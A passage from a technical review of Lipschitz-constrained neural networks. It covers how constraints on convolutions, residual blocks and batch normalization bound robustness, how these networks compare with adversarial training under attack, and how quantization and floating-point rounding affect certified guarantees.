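The layer with perpendicular rows of length 1 is non-expansive, but it no longer preserves all lengths, because at least 1,024 directions of the image have no effect on its output. The layer removes any part of the signal or perturbation along these directions, while a perturbation along the remaining ones keeps its full length. The constraint does not apply to the last layer, where Cisse and colleagues use ordinary weight decay, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network depends on the size of that layer's weights.

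### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, to every k × k patch of the image. Reshaping the kernel gives a matrix that maps the values in a patch to the output channels at that position. Many implementations constrain this matrix because it is small. But the patches overlap, so each input value appears in up to k² of them. The squared norm of all the patches together can therefore be k² times that of the input, and the layer's Lipschitz constant can be k times the spectral norm of the reshaped matrix. For one-dimensional signals, Cisse and colleagues derive the corresponding factor, the square root of the kernel's width.

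A 3 × 3 kernel for a single channel, with all nine weights equal to ⅓, reaches the factor of 3. Reshaped into a row of nine numbers, it has a spectral norm of 1, so it passes the constraint. But if a perturbation brightens every pixel by 0.01, each output away from the border rises by 9 · ⅓ · 0.01 = 0.03, three times as much. ReLU doesn't reduce this increase because it is positive. Ten such layers could amplify a perturbation by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, even though each reshaped matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

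Cisse and colleagues correct for this by dividing the layer's output by k for a k × k kernel. The bound then holds for every kernel, but many kernels don't need such a large correction. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with a 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere copies its input, so dividing by 3 shrinks everything to a third of its size. Ten such layers would shrink both the signal and the perturbation to 1/59,049 of their size.

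Power iteration is more precise when it applies the whole convolutional layer and its transpose to an image instead of multiplying by the reshaped matrix. Exact orthogonality can be achieved with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies without changing its length as a vector. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges then becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each matrix orthogonal. The layer must perform a Fourier transform and its inverse on every input, in both training and use. The matrix exponential also has a convolutional version, but it computes the series anew for each input, so the computation needed in use grows with the number of terms.

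### Residual additions

A residual block that adds a non-expansive branch g(x) to its input x can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, a·x + b·g(x), where a and b are at least 0 and add up to 1. The block's constant is then at most a + b = 1. The network learns the two weights, and after each training step the algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted pair. For example, if a step leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, the algorithm subtracts 0.1 from each to get 0.6 and 0.4.

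Newhouse and colleagues instead fix the weights at (N − 1)/N for the input and 1/N for the branch, where N is the number of layers. But averaging weakens both parts. With N = 10, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original input passes straight through all ten layers.

Training can also constrain a block as a whole. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, derive a matrix inequality that covers the skip connection and several inner layers together, so the inner layers need not all be non-expansive on their own. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, do the same for whole networks without skip connections. The computation in the main step of their method grows with the cube of the number of activation functions. They also show that splitting the condition by layer reduces this computation,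 but each layer's condition then becomes a limit on its spectral norm, which removes the advantage of treating the layers jointly.

### Batch normalization

Many image classifiers apply batch normalization after each weight matrix. During training, it subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch of inputs, divides by the feature's standard deviation over the batch, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, it uses stored averages in place of the batch's mean and standard deviation.

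If a constraint divides W by 10, the standard deviation of the layer's outputs also falls by a factor of 10. Batch normalization then divides by this smaller number, which cancels the effect of the constraint. The spectral norm of W therefore does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the two steps together, which depends on the learned scale and on how much each feature varies. After training, batch normalization uses stored averages and multiplies each feature by a fixed number, so one can merge these numbers into W and bound the spectral norm of the merged matrix.

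During training the multiplier depends on the batch, and a small change in the inputs can alter it. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, study this case. They treat a whole batch as a matrix X with one row per input and one column per feature, and their simplified batch normalization scales every column to length 1. They prove that for every depth m there are orthogonal weight matrices for which the network's Lipschitz constant is at least

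C · e^(γm)

with positive constants C and γ that do not depend on m. The activation functions are linear, so all of the growth comes from normalization. The proof also extends to the version that subtracts the mean and to ReLU networks, but for ReLU it adds a shift that keeps every value positive, so that ReLU never cuts anything off.

A batch of two inputs with two features each shows the mechanism. Let the inputs be (1, 1) and (0.01, −0.01), and let the orthogonal matrix replace the two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The inputs become (1.414, 0) and (0, 0.014). Normalization scales the second column to length 1, which enlarges 0.014 to 1. If the second input is (−0.01, 0.01) instead, the same entry becomes −1. An input change of length 0.028 therefore changes the output by 2, which is 71 times as large, although the weight matrix preserves all lengths.

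The proof compares two nearly equal batches. In the first, some combination of features is exactly zero for every input, and in the second it is almost zero. With suitably chosen orthogonal matrices, each normalization enlarges the second batch's tiny component a little more, until it is as large as the rest. The component stays zero in the first batch, so the outputs end up a fixed distance apart, even though the initial distance can be exponentially small in the depth.

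This lower bound is less surprising than it looks, because the simplified normalization has no finite Lipschitz constant even in a single layer. In the example, replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers increases the amplification without limit. Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance, which limits the factor per layer. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion also holds for this version. The conclusion doesn't cover a deployed network with stored averages, where the inputs can't change the multiplier.

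They also tested how common the effect is. The distance between the specially constructed batches grew exponentially with depth, as predicted, but the distance between random pairs of nearby batches stayed almost flat, even at the 95th percentile. Soleymani and colleagues prove that a suitable final layer turns the construction into a classifier that an exponentially small perturbation can fool. But they choose both the weights and the final layer for this purpose, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

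For trained networks, they reasoned that images are close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of an image, and that noise should do more damage if it adds new patterns. They used a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), all with batch normalization. They compared four kinds of random noise with equal energy: independent noise in each pixel, one random offset per row, one per column, and noise that changes only the strength of the patterns already in the image. Accuracy, confidence and margins fell less under the last kind than under the other three.

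However, the link to the theorem is weak. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with one row per input, whereas the experiments measure the rank of a single image. Row and column offsets often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it, yet they did more damage than noise confined to the existing patterns, so a rise in rank can't be the whole explanation.

A more direct comparison is with similar networks that lack batch normalization. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at low noise and then failed abruptly, while those without it declined more gradually. The noise was all random, so these experiments don't measure adversarial robustness.

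## How much robustness does a Lipschitz bound give without quantization?

Bounding the Lipschitz constant of every layer limits how much a perturbation can change the scores, but experiments are needed to measure how many predictions withstand an attack. These experiments must leave out activation quantizers to isolate the effect of the bound. The bound makes image classifiers more robust, but adversarial training protects them better against known attacks.

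### The Parseval experiments

Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on SVHN. Each Parseval network had an ordinary counterpart with weight decay, batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They attacked all the networks with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. On the two CIFAR datasets, they also trained versions of the networks on adversarial examples, replacing half the images in every batch with copies perturbed by FGSM at varying strengths.

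They measured perturbation size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a lower number means a stronger attack. At 40 dB the perturbation's norm is 1% of the image's, and at 33 dB it is about 2.2%. If the pixel values have a root mean square of half the brightness range, 33 dB corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.9/255, well below the 8/255 common today. The CIFAR-10 accuracies were as follows.

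| Network | Clean | 50 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 90.2% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.5% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.1% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

The constraint raised accuracy by about five percentage points at 40 dB but by only two at 33 dB, where adversarial training added almost 18. When both networks were trained adversarially, the constraint made almost no difference at either strength. A Parseval network with orthogonal weights but ordinary residual sums reached 61.4% at 33 dB, less than the unconstrained network, so the weighted averages that keep each residual block non-expansive seem to matter.

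On CIFAR-100, the constraint helped more without adversarial training, raising accuracy at 40 dB from 44.6% to 55.4%. On SVHN, the gain at 40 dB was less than one percentage point. Cisse and colleagues suggested that the constraint protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image while adversarial training helps further away, so combining them should work well against strong attacks. Their CIFAR-100 results at 33 dB contradict this, because with adversarial training the Parseval network reached 39.6% accuracy and the ordinary one 51.8%.

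The main weakness of these experiments is their attack, which takes a single gradient step and so often misses adversarial perturbations that a longer search would find. Tsuzuku and colleagues later ran a 100-step attack on SVHN, and the Parseval network did slightly worse than one with plain weight decay.

### Tighter bounds under a stronger attack

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with fixed Lipschitz bounds between 1 and 128 and no adversarial training. They compared these with a network that had PGD adversarial training. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. One of the four uses no gradients, so gradient masking is less likely to defeat AutoAttack. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, note that AutoAttack lowered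 the reported robust accuracy of 48 of 49 published defences, in eight cases by more than 30 percentage points.

The AutoAttack budget was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Certified accuracy refers to the smaller ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | None |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | None |
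| Bound of 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| Bound of 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| Bound of 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| Bound of 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| Bound of 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |

Even the loosest bound raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to about a third, while lowering clean accuracy by 4.4 points. Hardly any of this gain is certified, even though the certificates cover a much smaller radius than the attack. The constrained networks had a somewhat different architecture from the unconstrained ones, which may account for part of the difference in accuracy.

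The network with a bound of 32 and the adversarially trained network both classified about 87% of clean images correctly, but under attack the adversarially trained one was 20 points more accurate. No choice of bound closed the gap. But adversarial training gives no certificate, so a better attack could lower its 61.9% accuracy under attack.

### Why a bound of 1 costs accuracy

Tightening the bound from 4 to 1 made all three figures worse. This is surprising, because the network with a bound of 128 would become 1-Lipschitz if its scores were divided by 128, and its clean accuracy would stay at 88.6%. Accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers therefore exist, but training with a bound of 1 did not produce one.

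A likely reason is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes these probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. To give the correct class a probability of 90% when the other nine classes have equal scores, it needs a margin of 4.4. With L = 1, that margin would certify a radius of 3.1, about 22 times the radius in the table. On most images these networks' margins are far smaller, so their confidence stays low. The network with a bound of 1 was right 63% of the time, but its average confidence was about 40%.

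Cross-entropy therefore remains high even on easy images. Training continues to push towards larger margins on these images, probably at the expense of images near the boundary between two classes. With a looser bound, the network quickly becomes confident about easy images, and they then have little influence on training.

Using ReLU can also reduce the margin. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so it is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where the first layer produces the pair (x, −x) and the second adds the two results. Each of the two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each by √2 makes both layers 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes |x|/2, which halves any margin based on this output.

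GroupSort avoids this loss by sorting the values within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. If a first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, GroupSort turns this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. A second layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 then gives |x|, and both layers have a spectral norm of 1. Brau and colleagues explain that plain ReLU networks with bounded layers cannot represent |x| without reducing its slope. Residual 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output even with ReLU, so the limitation comes from combining ReLU with a plain chain of layers.

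### Losses that enlarge the margin

A loss can also reward the certified radius directly. For a network with Lipschitz bound L and a target radius ε, the hinge loss is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

where M is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the target margin is 0.2. An image with M = 0.05 contributes a loss of 0.15, and one with M = 0.3 contributes nothing, so training can concentrate on images that lack a certificate.

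A smoother alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. This is equivalent to adding the offset to all the other scores, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. Training also divides the scores by a constant called the temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by the temperature is equivalent to dividing L by it, so a network with a nominal bound of 1 and a low temperature trains like one with a much looser bound.

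Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) chooses the bound automatically. After every pass through the training data, it uses a held-out tenth of the images to find the number T such that dividing the scores by T makes the network's confidence match its accuracy. It then divides the bound by T. If the network is overconfident and T is 1.25, for example, a bound of 40 becomes 32. On CIFAR-10 the bound settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01 or at 10.

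With this bound, the network reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 43.3% under AutoAttack, close to the results with a fixed bound of 32. Adding an offset of 3 raised accuracy under attack to 53.0% and certified accuracy to 63.1%, both slightly higher than with the best fixed bound, but lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%. Adversarial training was still almost nine points more accurate under attack and ten points more accurate on clean images. Certified accuracy without the offset is uncertain because it is 34.5% in the main comparison but 25.8% in another table for what appears to be the same setting.

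The certified share was much smaller on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, LiST without an offset reached 42.8% clean accuracy, 21.5% under AutoAttack and 12.9% certified, at the same budget and radius as before.

Brau and colleagues describe several other losses. GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified" and sets its score to the highest rival score plus √2 · L · ε. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.9 and √2 · L · ε is 0.2, the extra class has the highest score, 1.1, so the image is not certified at radius ε. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, then penalises this outcome. EMMA adapts the offset to the current closest rival instead of requiring the same lead over every class.

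BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025, uses a loss that reduces the influence of images whose margins already exceed the target comfortably. Its layers have weights of the form

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

which is a reflection. It reverses every direction spanned by the columns of θ and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. For example, if θ has the single column (1, 1), W sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and keeps (1, −1) as it is. W is therefore orthogonal. The matrix θᵀθ that needs inverting is small when θ has few columns.

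LipNeXt (2026) avoids training convolution kernels because there is no method for keeping them orthogonal during optimization. Each layer instead multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts values to neighbouring positions in the image, and multiplies by Rᵀ. All three steps preserve length, and over many layers the shifts spread information across the image much as convolutions do. Since only R needs training, the optimizer can keep it orthogonal directly. LipNeXt scales to a billion parameters.

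### Certified accuracy and the record of adversarial training

The highest robust accuracy that Brau and colleagues report for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 74%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached with 300 million images from a generative model and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This figure is 11 points above the 63.1% certified accuracy of LiST, but the two are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

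Benchmarks for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually allow an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which permits perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. The certificate covers lengths only up to 0.14, so the adversarially trained network faces a much harder test. But its 74% is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit for any attack within the certified radius. The two networks were also trained on very different amounts of data. The AutoAttack comparison by Chiron and colleagues avoids most of these problems by using the same norm, budget and attack for both methods, and adversarial training performed better.

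A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues cite flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the original GloRo software. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but more images had adversarial perturbations within that radius than the software had left uncertified.

More data improves both Lipschitz-bounded and adversarial training, but with diminishing returns. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training data for Lipschitz-bounded CIFAR-10 networks adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Expanding the standard training set from 50,000 images to 300 million would take between 12 and 13 doublings. If each added five percentage points, a network that started at 63% would end above 100%, so the gains must shrink before then. For adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate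 that approaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the scale of their record run.

Extra data helps certified accuracy only if the Lipschitz bound stays tight. When Chiron and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images, LiST loosened the bound from 15.7 to 34.7. Clean accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.9%, but certified accuracy fell from 37.6% to 25.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed.

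### Transformers

Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant because their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. As with the function x², the slope grows without limit as the input grows. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention weights, removed the normalization layers and limited the norm of every weight matrix.

Their 145-million-parameter language model, with a limit of 16 per matrix, needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text to match its baseline. With a limit of 8, the bound was still 10¹¹⁰, and accuracy was 36.5%, about three percentage points below the baseline. A small model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the trade-off between the bound and accuracy depends heavily on the task and the size of the model.

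These experiments measured accuracy and training stability, not resistance to attacks. To test robustness, Newhouse and colleagues ran ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 images against the two simple CIFAR-10 networks, whose Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. They used no adversarial training, and the network with the smaller bound kept its accuracy better. Both bounds use the root-mean-square norm. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, multiplying by √(10/3,072) converts them to the Euclidean norm, giving about 0.87 and 435. Both networks had only 45% clean accuracy, so they are a poor guide to how much robustness a useful classifier would gain. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

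### Object detection

An object detector has to draw boxes around objects as well as name them. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds SSD, a widely used convolutional detector, with orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort. It leaves the part that predicts the boxes unconstrained and gives no certificates. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the convolutions' outputs, which loosens the bound but improves clean performance.

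The mAP@50 metric scores detectors from 0 to 100, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, the ordinary detector scored 78.7 on clean images, SLipSSD 65.1 and LipSSD 56.6. Six attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reduced the ordinary detector's score to between 0 and 2.6, and LipSSD's to between 16.6 and 52.0. Constrained layers cannot start from weights pretrained on other images, which may explain part of the loss in clean performance.

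They then combined the bound with adversarial training and raised the budget to 5. The adversarial training used two of the six attacks, PGD aimed at the class predictions and PGD aimed at the boxes. The detectors were not trained on the other four: DAG, which makes the detector assign wrong classes, and three versions of TOG, which make it detect nonexistent objects, miss real ones or mislabel them.

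| Detector | Clean | PGD on classes | PGD on boxes | DAG | TOG, invent | TOG, erase | TOG, mislabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

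As in classification, adversarial training alone protected far better than the bound alone at about the same clean score. Combining the two gave the best protection against all four attacks not used in training, by up to 15 points, and was only slightly behind the best result on the two that were used. The two methods plausibly complement each other, because adversarial training adapts a detector to particular attacks while the bound applies to every direction of change.

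LipSSD lost little accuracy on clean images in two more specialised datasets. On KITTI, a set of street scenes for autonomous driving, it scored 76.8 on clean images, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary detector. Under a PGD attack on the boxes with an ℓ2 budget of 1, LipSSD scored 70.4 and the ordinary detector scored 27.5. On LARD, a runway detection dataset, LipSSD scored 94.8 on clean images and 20.3 under the same attack, compared with 95.1 and 1.6 for the ordinary detector. These images had over three million values each, so an ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 0.14/255.

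### A bound that training only samples

Khan and colleagues constrain the network near the training images instead of bounding every layer. Their classifier maps an image to a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the embedding with stored examples of each class, called prototypes. Suppose no change to the embedding shorter than r can alter the prediction, and the mapping stretches distances around the image by a factor of at most L. A perturbation shorter than r/L then moves the embedding by less than r, so the prediction stays the same.

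To keep the Lipschitz constant L small, the training method adds Gaussian noise to images and penalises the network whenever the embedding moves too far relative to the noise. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, which it replaces in the experiments. The method was tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, against FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, the constrained prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.20, while the unconstrained models failed almost completely.

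The formula for the radius is sound, but the trained network may not satisfy the bound L that training aims for. Random noise rarely points in the direction that a network amplifies most, so a network can pass nearly all of the sampled checks and still amplify an attacker's perturbation by much more than L. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they measured as empirical, not certified.

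## What does quantization do to a perturbation and to a guarantee?

The argument for combining Lipschitz bounds with quantization is that bounded layers keep a perturbation small and rounding then removes it. Whether it does depends on where the activations lie relative to the quantizer's thresholds, where rounding switches from one level to the next. The jumps at these thresholds also complicate robustness certificates.

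### Rounding activations

A quantizer with step size Δ moves each value within its range by at most Δ/2. Rounding can therefore make two values a distance d apart equal, if d is smaller than Δ, or move them almost d + Δ apart. With Δ = 0.4, for example, 0.61 and 0.99 both round to 0.8, but 0.59 and 1.01 round to 0.4 and 1.2, so a difference of 0.42 becomes 0.8.

A short calculation, which comes from no published paper, shows what happens on average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds and the perturbation moves it by d, with |d| ≤ Δ. It crosses a threshold with probability |d|/Δ. If it does, its rounded value changes by Δ, and otherwise the rounded value stays the same. The mean squared change after rounding is therefore

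(|d|/Δ) · Δ² = Δ · |d|

The mean squared change is never below d², because |d| is at most Δ. With Δ = 0.4 and d = 0.1, a quarter of the activations change by 0.4 and the rest don't change. The mean squared change is then 0.04, and its square root is 0.2, twice the original change.

For larger perturbations, let |d| = kΔ + r, where k is a whole number and r is the remainder. The activation then crosses either k or k + 1 thresholds, and the mean squared change is d² + r(Δ − r). The amount rounding adds to d² is at most Δ²/4, and is zero only if |d| is an exact multiple of the step size Δ.

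Rounding enlarges the smallest perturbations most, because it multiplies their root mean square by √(Δ/|d|). If a perturbation moves each of 4,096 activations by 0.001, its length is 0.064. With Δ = 0.4, about ten activations cross a threshold, and the length after rounding is about 1.28, 20 times the original. Bounding the layers before the quantizer still helps, because fewer activations cross a threshold when d is small, but the benefit is less than proportional. Reducing d from 0.1 to 0.025 only halves the root mean square after rounding, from 0.2 to 0.1.

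Rounding preserves the size and sign of the average change. If a quarter of the activations jump by 0.4 and the rest stay unchanged, the average change is still 0.1. Suppose the next layer adds up 100 activations that the attacker has raised by 0.1 each. The sum rises by 10 without rounding and by about 10 with it (standard deviation 1.7). Rounding adds some noise but does not remove the coordinated shift that the attacker wanted. A white-box attacker may do better than this average by targeting activations just below a rounding threshold.

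Rounding does remove a perturbation where activations sit away from the thresholds. Many activations are 0 after ReLU, for example. If the perturbation raises one of them to 0.1, the quantizer with Δ = 0.4 returns it to 0. Similarly, an activation that ReLU6 has capped at 6 can fall to 5.9 and still round to 6. Suppose a share p of the activations that the perturbation moves sit safely on a level in this way, and the others are evenly spread. The mean squared change is then (1 − p) · Δ · |d|, which is smaller than d² only if

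p > 1 − |d|/Δ

With Δ = 0.4, more than 75% of the moved activations must sit on a level if d = 0.1, and more than 97.5% if d = 0.01. Activations that ReLU holds at 0 with and without the perturbation don't count towards this share, because the quantizer has nothing to remove from them. Real activations may be far from evenly spread, and Lin, Gan and Han measured the effect of rounding on them directly in their Defensive Quantization experiments.

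Removing the perturbation completely is even harder. If an attacker can move each of 4,096 evenly spread activations by up to 0.001 in either direction, each activation has a 99.5% chance of being too far from a quantization threshold to cross it. If their positions are independent, the chance that all of them are too far away is about one in a billion.

### Rounding weights

Weight quantization replaces a layer's matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW contains the rounding errors. These errors are the same for every input, so the layer remains linear and keeps a finite Lipschitz constant. By the triangle inequality,

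‖W + ΔW‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + ‖ΔW‖

For an orthogonal 64 × 64 matrix with weights between −0.5 and 0.5, the quantization step is 1/255, or about 0.004, at 8 bits and 1/15, or about 0.067, at 4 bits. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed, their standard deviation σ is the step size divided by √12, and the spectral norm of the n × n error matrix ΔW is close to 2σ√n. This gives ‖ΔW‖ ≈ 0.02 at 8 bits and 0.31 at 4 bits. Over ten such layers, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to about 1.2 at 8 bits and to about 15 at 4 bits.

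The triangle inequality gives the worst case, in which the rounding errors stretch the same direction as W and push the output the same way. If the errors are unrelated to W, the norm of the 4-bit matrix is about 1.22 by random-matrix theory, instead of 1.31, and the bound for ten layers is about 7. Errors that are correlated with each other could have a larger norm than independent ones. If every weight in the 4-bit matrix were off by half a step with the same sign, ‖ΔW‖ would be 2.1.

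A certificate can still hold after rounding if it is computed from the norms of the rounded matrices. A quantized layer usually stores its weights as integers multiplied by a common scale, so dividing that scale by the new norm restores a norm of 1 and makes the layer non-expansive again without changing the integers. This doesn't restore orthogonality, because rounding also pushes some singular values below 1 and rescaling lowers them further. Some methods choose the quantizer to keep ‖ΔW‖ small.

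Weight rounding also changes the scores for unperturbed inputs. Let h₀ be the input, let hₖ be the output of layer k before quantization, and let Ŵₖ = Wₖ + ΔWₖ. Layer k introduces a new error of length at most ‖ΔWₖ‖ · ‖hₖ₋₁‖, and each later layer can stretch it by at most its own norm. For a network of K layers with ReLU, the scores therefore move by at most

Σₖ ‖ΔWₖ‖ · ‖hₖ₋₁‖ · ‖Ŵₖ₊₁‖ · … · ‖Ŵ_K‖

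In the ten-layer example without biases, no activation vector is longer than the input, and the sum is about 0.2 times the input's length at 8 bits and almost 14 times at 4 bits. The 4-bit bound is too large to be useful, though the true error is probably far smaller.

Quantization may move a model's decision boundary even when it preserves accuracy. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) examines small changes to a person's data that reverse an automated decision. On ADULT, a dataset for predicting income, 12.1% of the changes that worked on a full-precision model failed after quantization with a method aimed at accuracy. The paper is about advice to applicants rather than attacks, but both depend on where the boundary lies near an input.

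### Why the plain certificate fails with activation quantizers

With activation quantizers, the network has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius m/(√2·L) is zero. One can still bound the change by treating rounding separately. For a layer with n activations, rounding moves each of the two vectors by at most Δ√n/2, so

‖Q(u) − Q(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + Δ√n

If every layer is non-expansive, later layers don't amplify the Δ√n that each quantizer can add to the distance. After K layers, each followed by a quantizer, two inputs ‖δ‖ apart give outputs at most ‖δ‖ + K·Δ√n apart. The perturbation can't change the prediction if the margin exceeds √2 times this bound.

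In a network with ten layers of 4,096 units and activations between 0 and 6, the quantization step Δ at 8 bits is 6/255, or about 0.024. Each quantizer then adds 1.5 to the bound on the perturbation, and all ten add about 15. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.4 and the total is about 256. Certifying even a tiny perturbation would require a margin of more than 21 at 8 bits, compared with 0.2 for the usual radius of 36/255 without quantization. The plain certificate therefore gives no guarantee for such a quantized network.

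The additive bound assumes that every activation in every layer crosses a threshold in the worst possible direction. If the rounding errors for the two inputs were independent and evenly distributed, their squares would add, and ten layers would contribute at most about 1.9 at 8 bits and 33 at 4 bits. This estimates typical behaviour, and an attacker may find inputs that exceed it. But it suggests that the worst-case sum is several times too large, and that a network without a certificate may still resist attacks.

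### Certificates and floating-point arithmetic

Ordinary full-precision networks have a milder form of the same problem, because computers round every multiplication and addition. Brau and colleagues point out that certificates are proved for real numbers, while both the network and the program that certifies it use floating-point arithmetic. They add that LipNeXt maintains its orthogonality constraint in reduced precision to save computation, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout.

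*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifying program written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The program computes with exact fractions. For each pair of classes, it bounds how fast the difference between their scores can change. This bound is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. An input passes at radius ε if the predicted class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

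The proof requires computed norms that are never below the true ones, which rules out power iteration because it approaches the spectral norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It replaces M with MᵀM several times, squaring every singular value each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking square roots. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, the bounds after zero, one and two rounds are 3.16, 3.009 and 3.00006.

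While preparing this work, Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the original GloRo software. One was in its power iteration, which adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are very small, the added 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, and the software underestimates the norm. They exploited this flaw with an MNIST network that had no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, although they found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

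Another flaw made the software certify any input whose scores are all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. In the third, floating-point rounding reduced the computed Lipschitz constants of a network with tiny weights to 0, so the software certified every input at every radius.

Soundness reduced certified accuracy only slightly. On a robustly trained MNIST network, the verified program certified 95.40% of test images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.3, 0.01 percentage points below the GloRo figure. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141, it certified 35.95%, 0.22 points below GloRo. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of clean images correctly, because the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Computing that network's norms in exact fractions took 19 hours, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds to check.

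Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that their proof still assumes a network that runs in exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found that the certificates don't always leave enough slack to absorb the network's own rounding. The verified program certified some inputs even though the network classified a neighbour within the certified radius differently. The radii for these inputs were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32, the usual 32-bit format, and between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in the 16-bit format float16, so coarser rounding produced failures at much larger radii.

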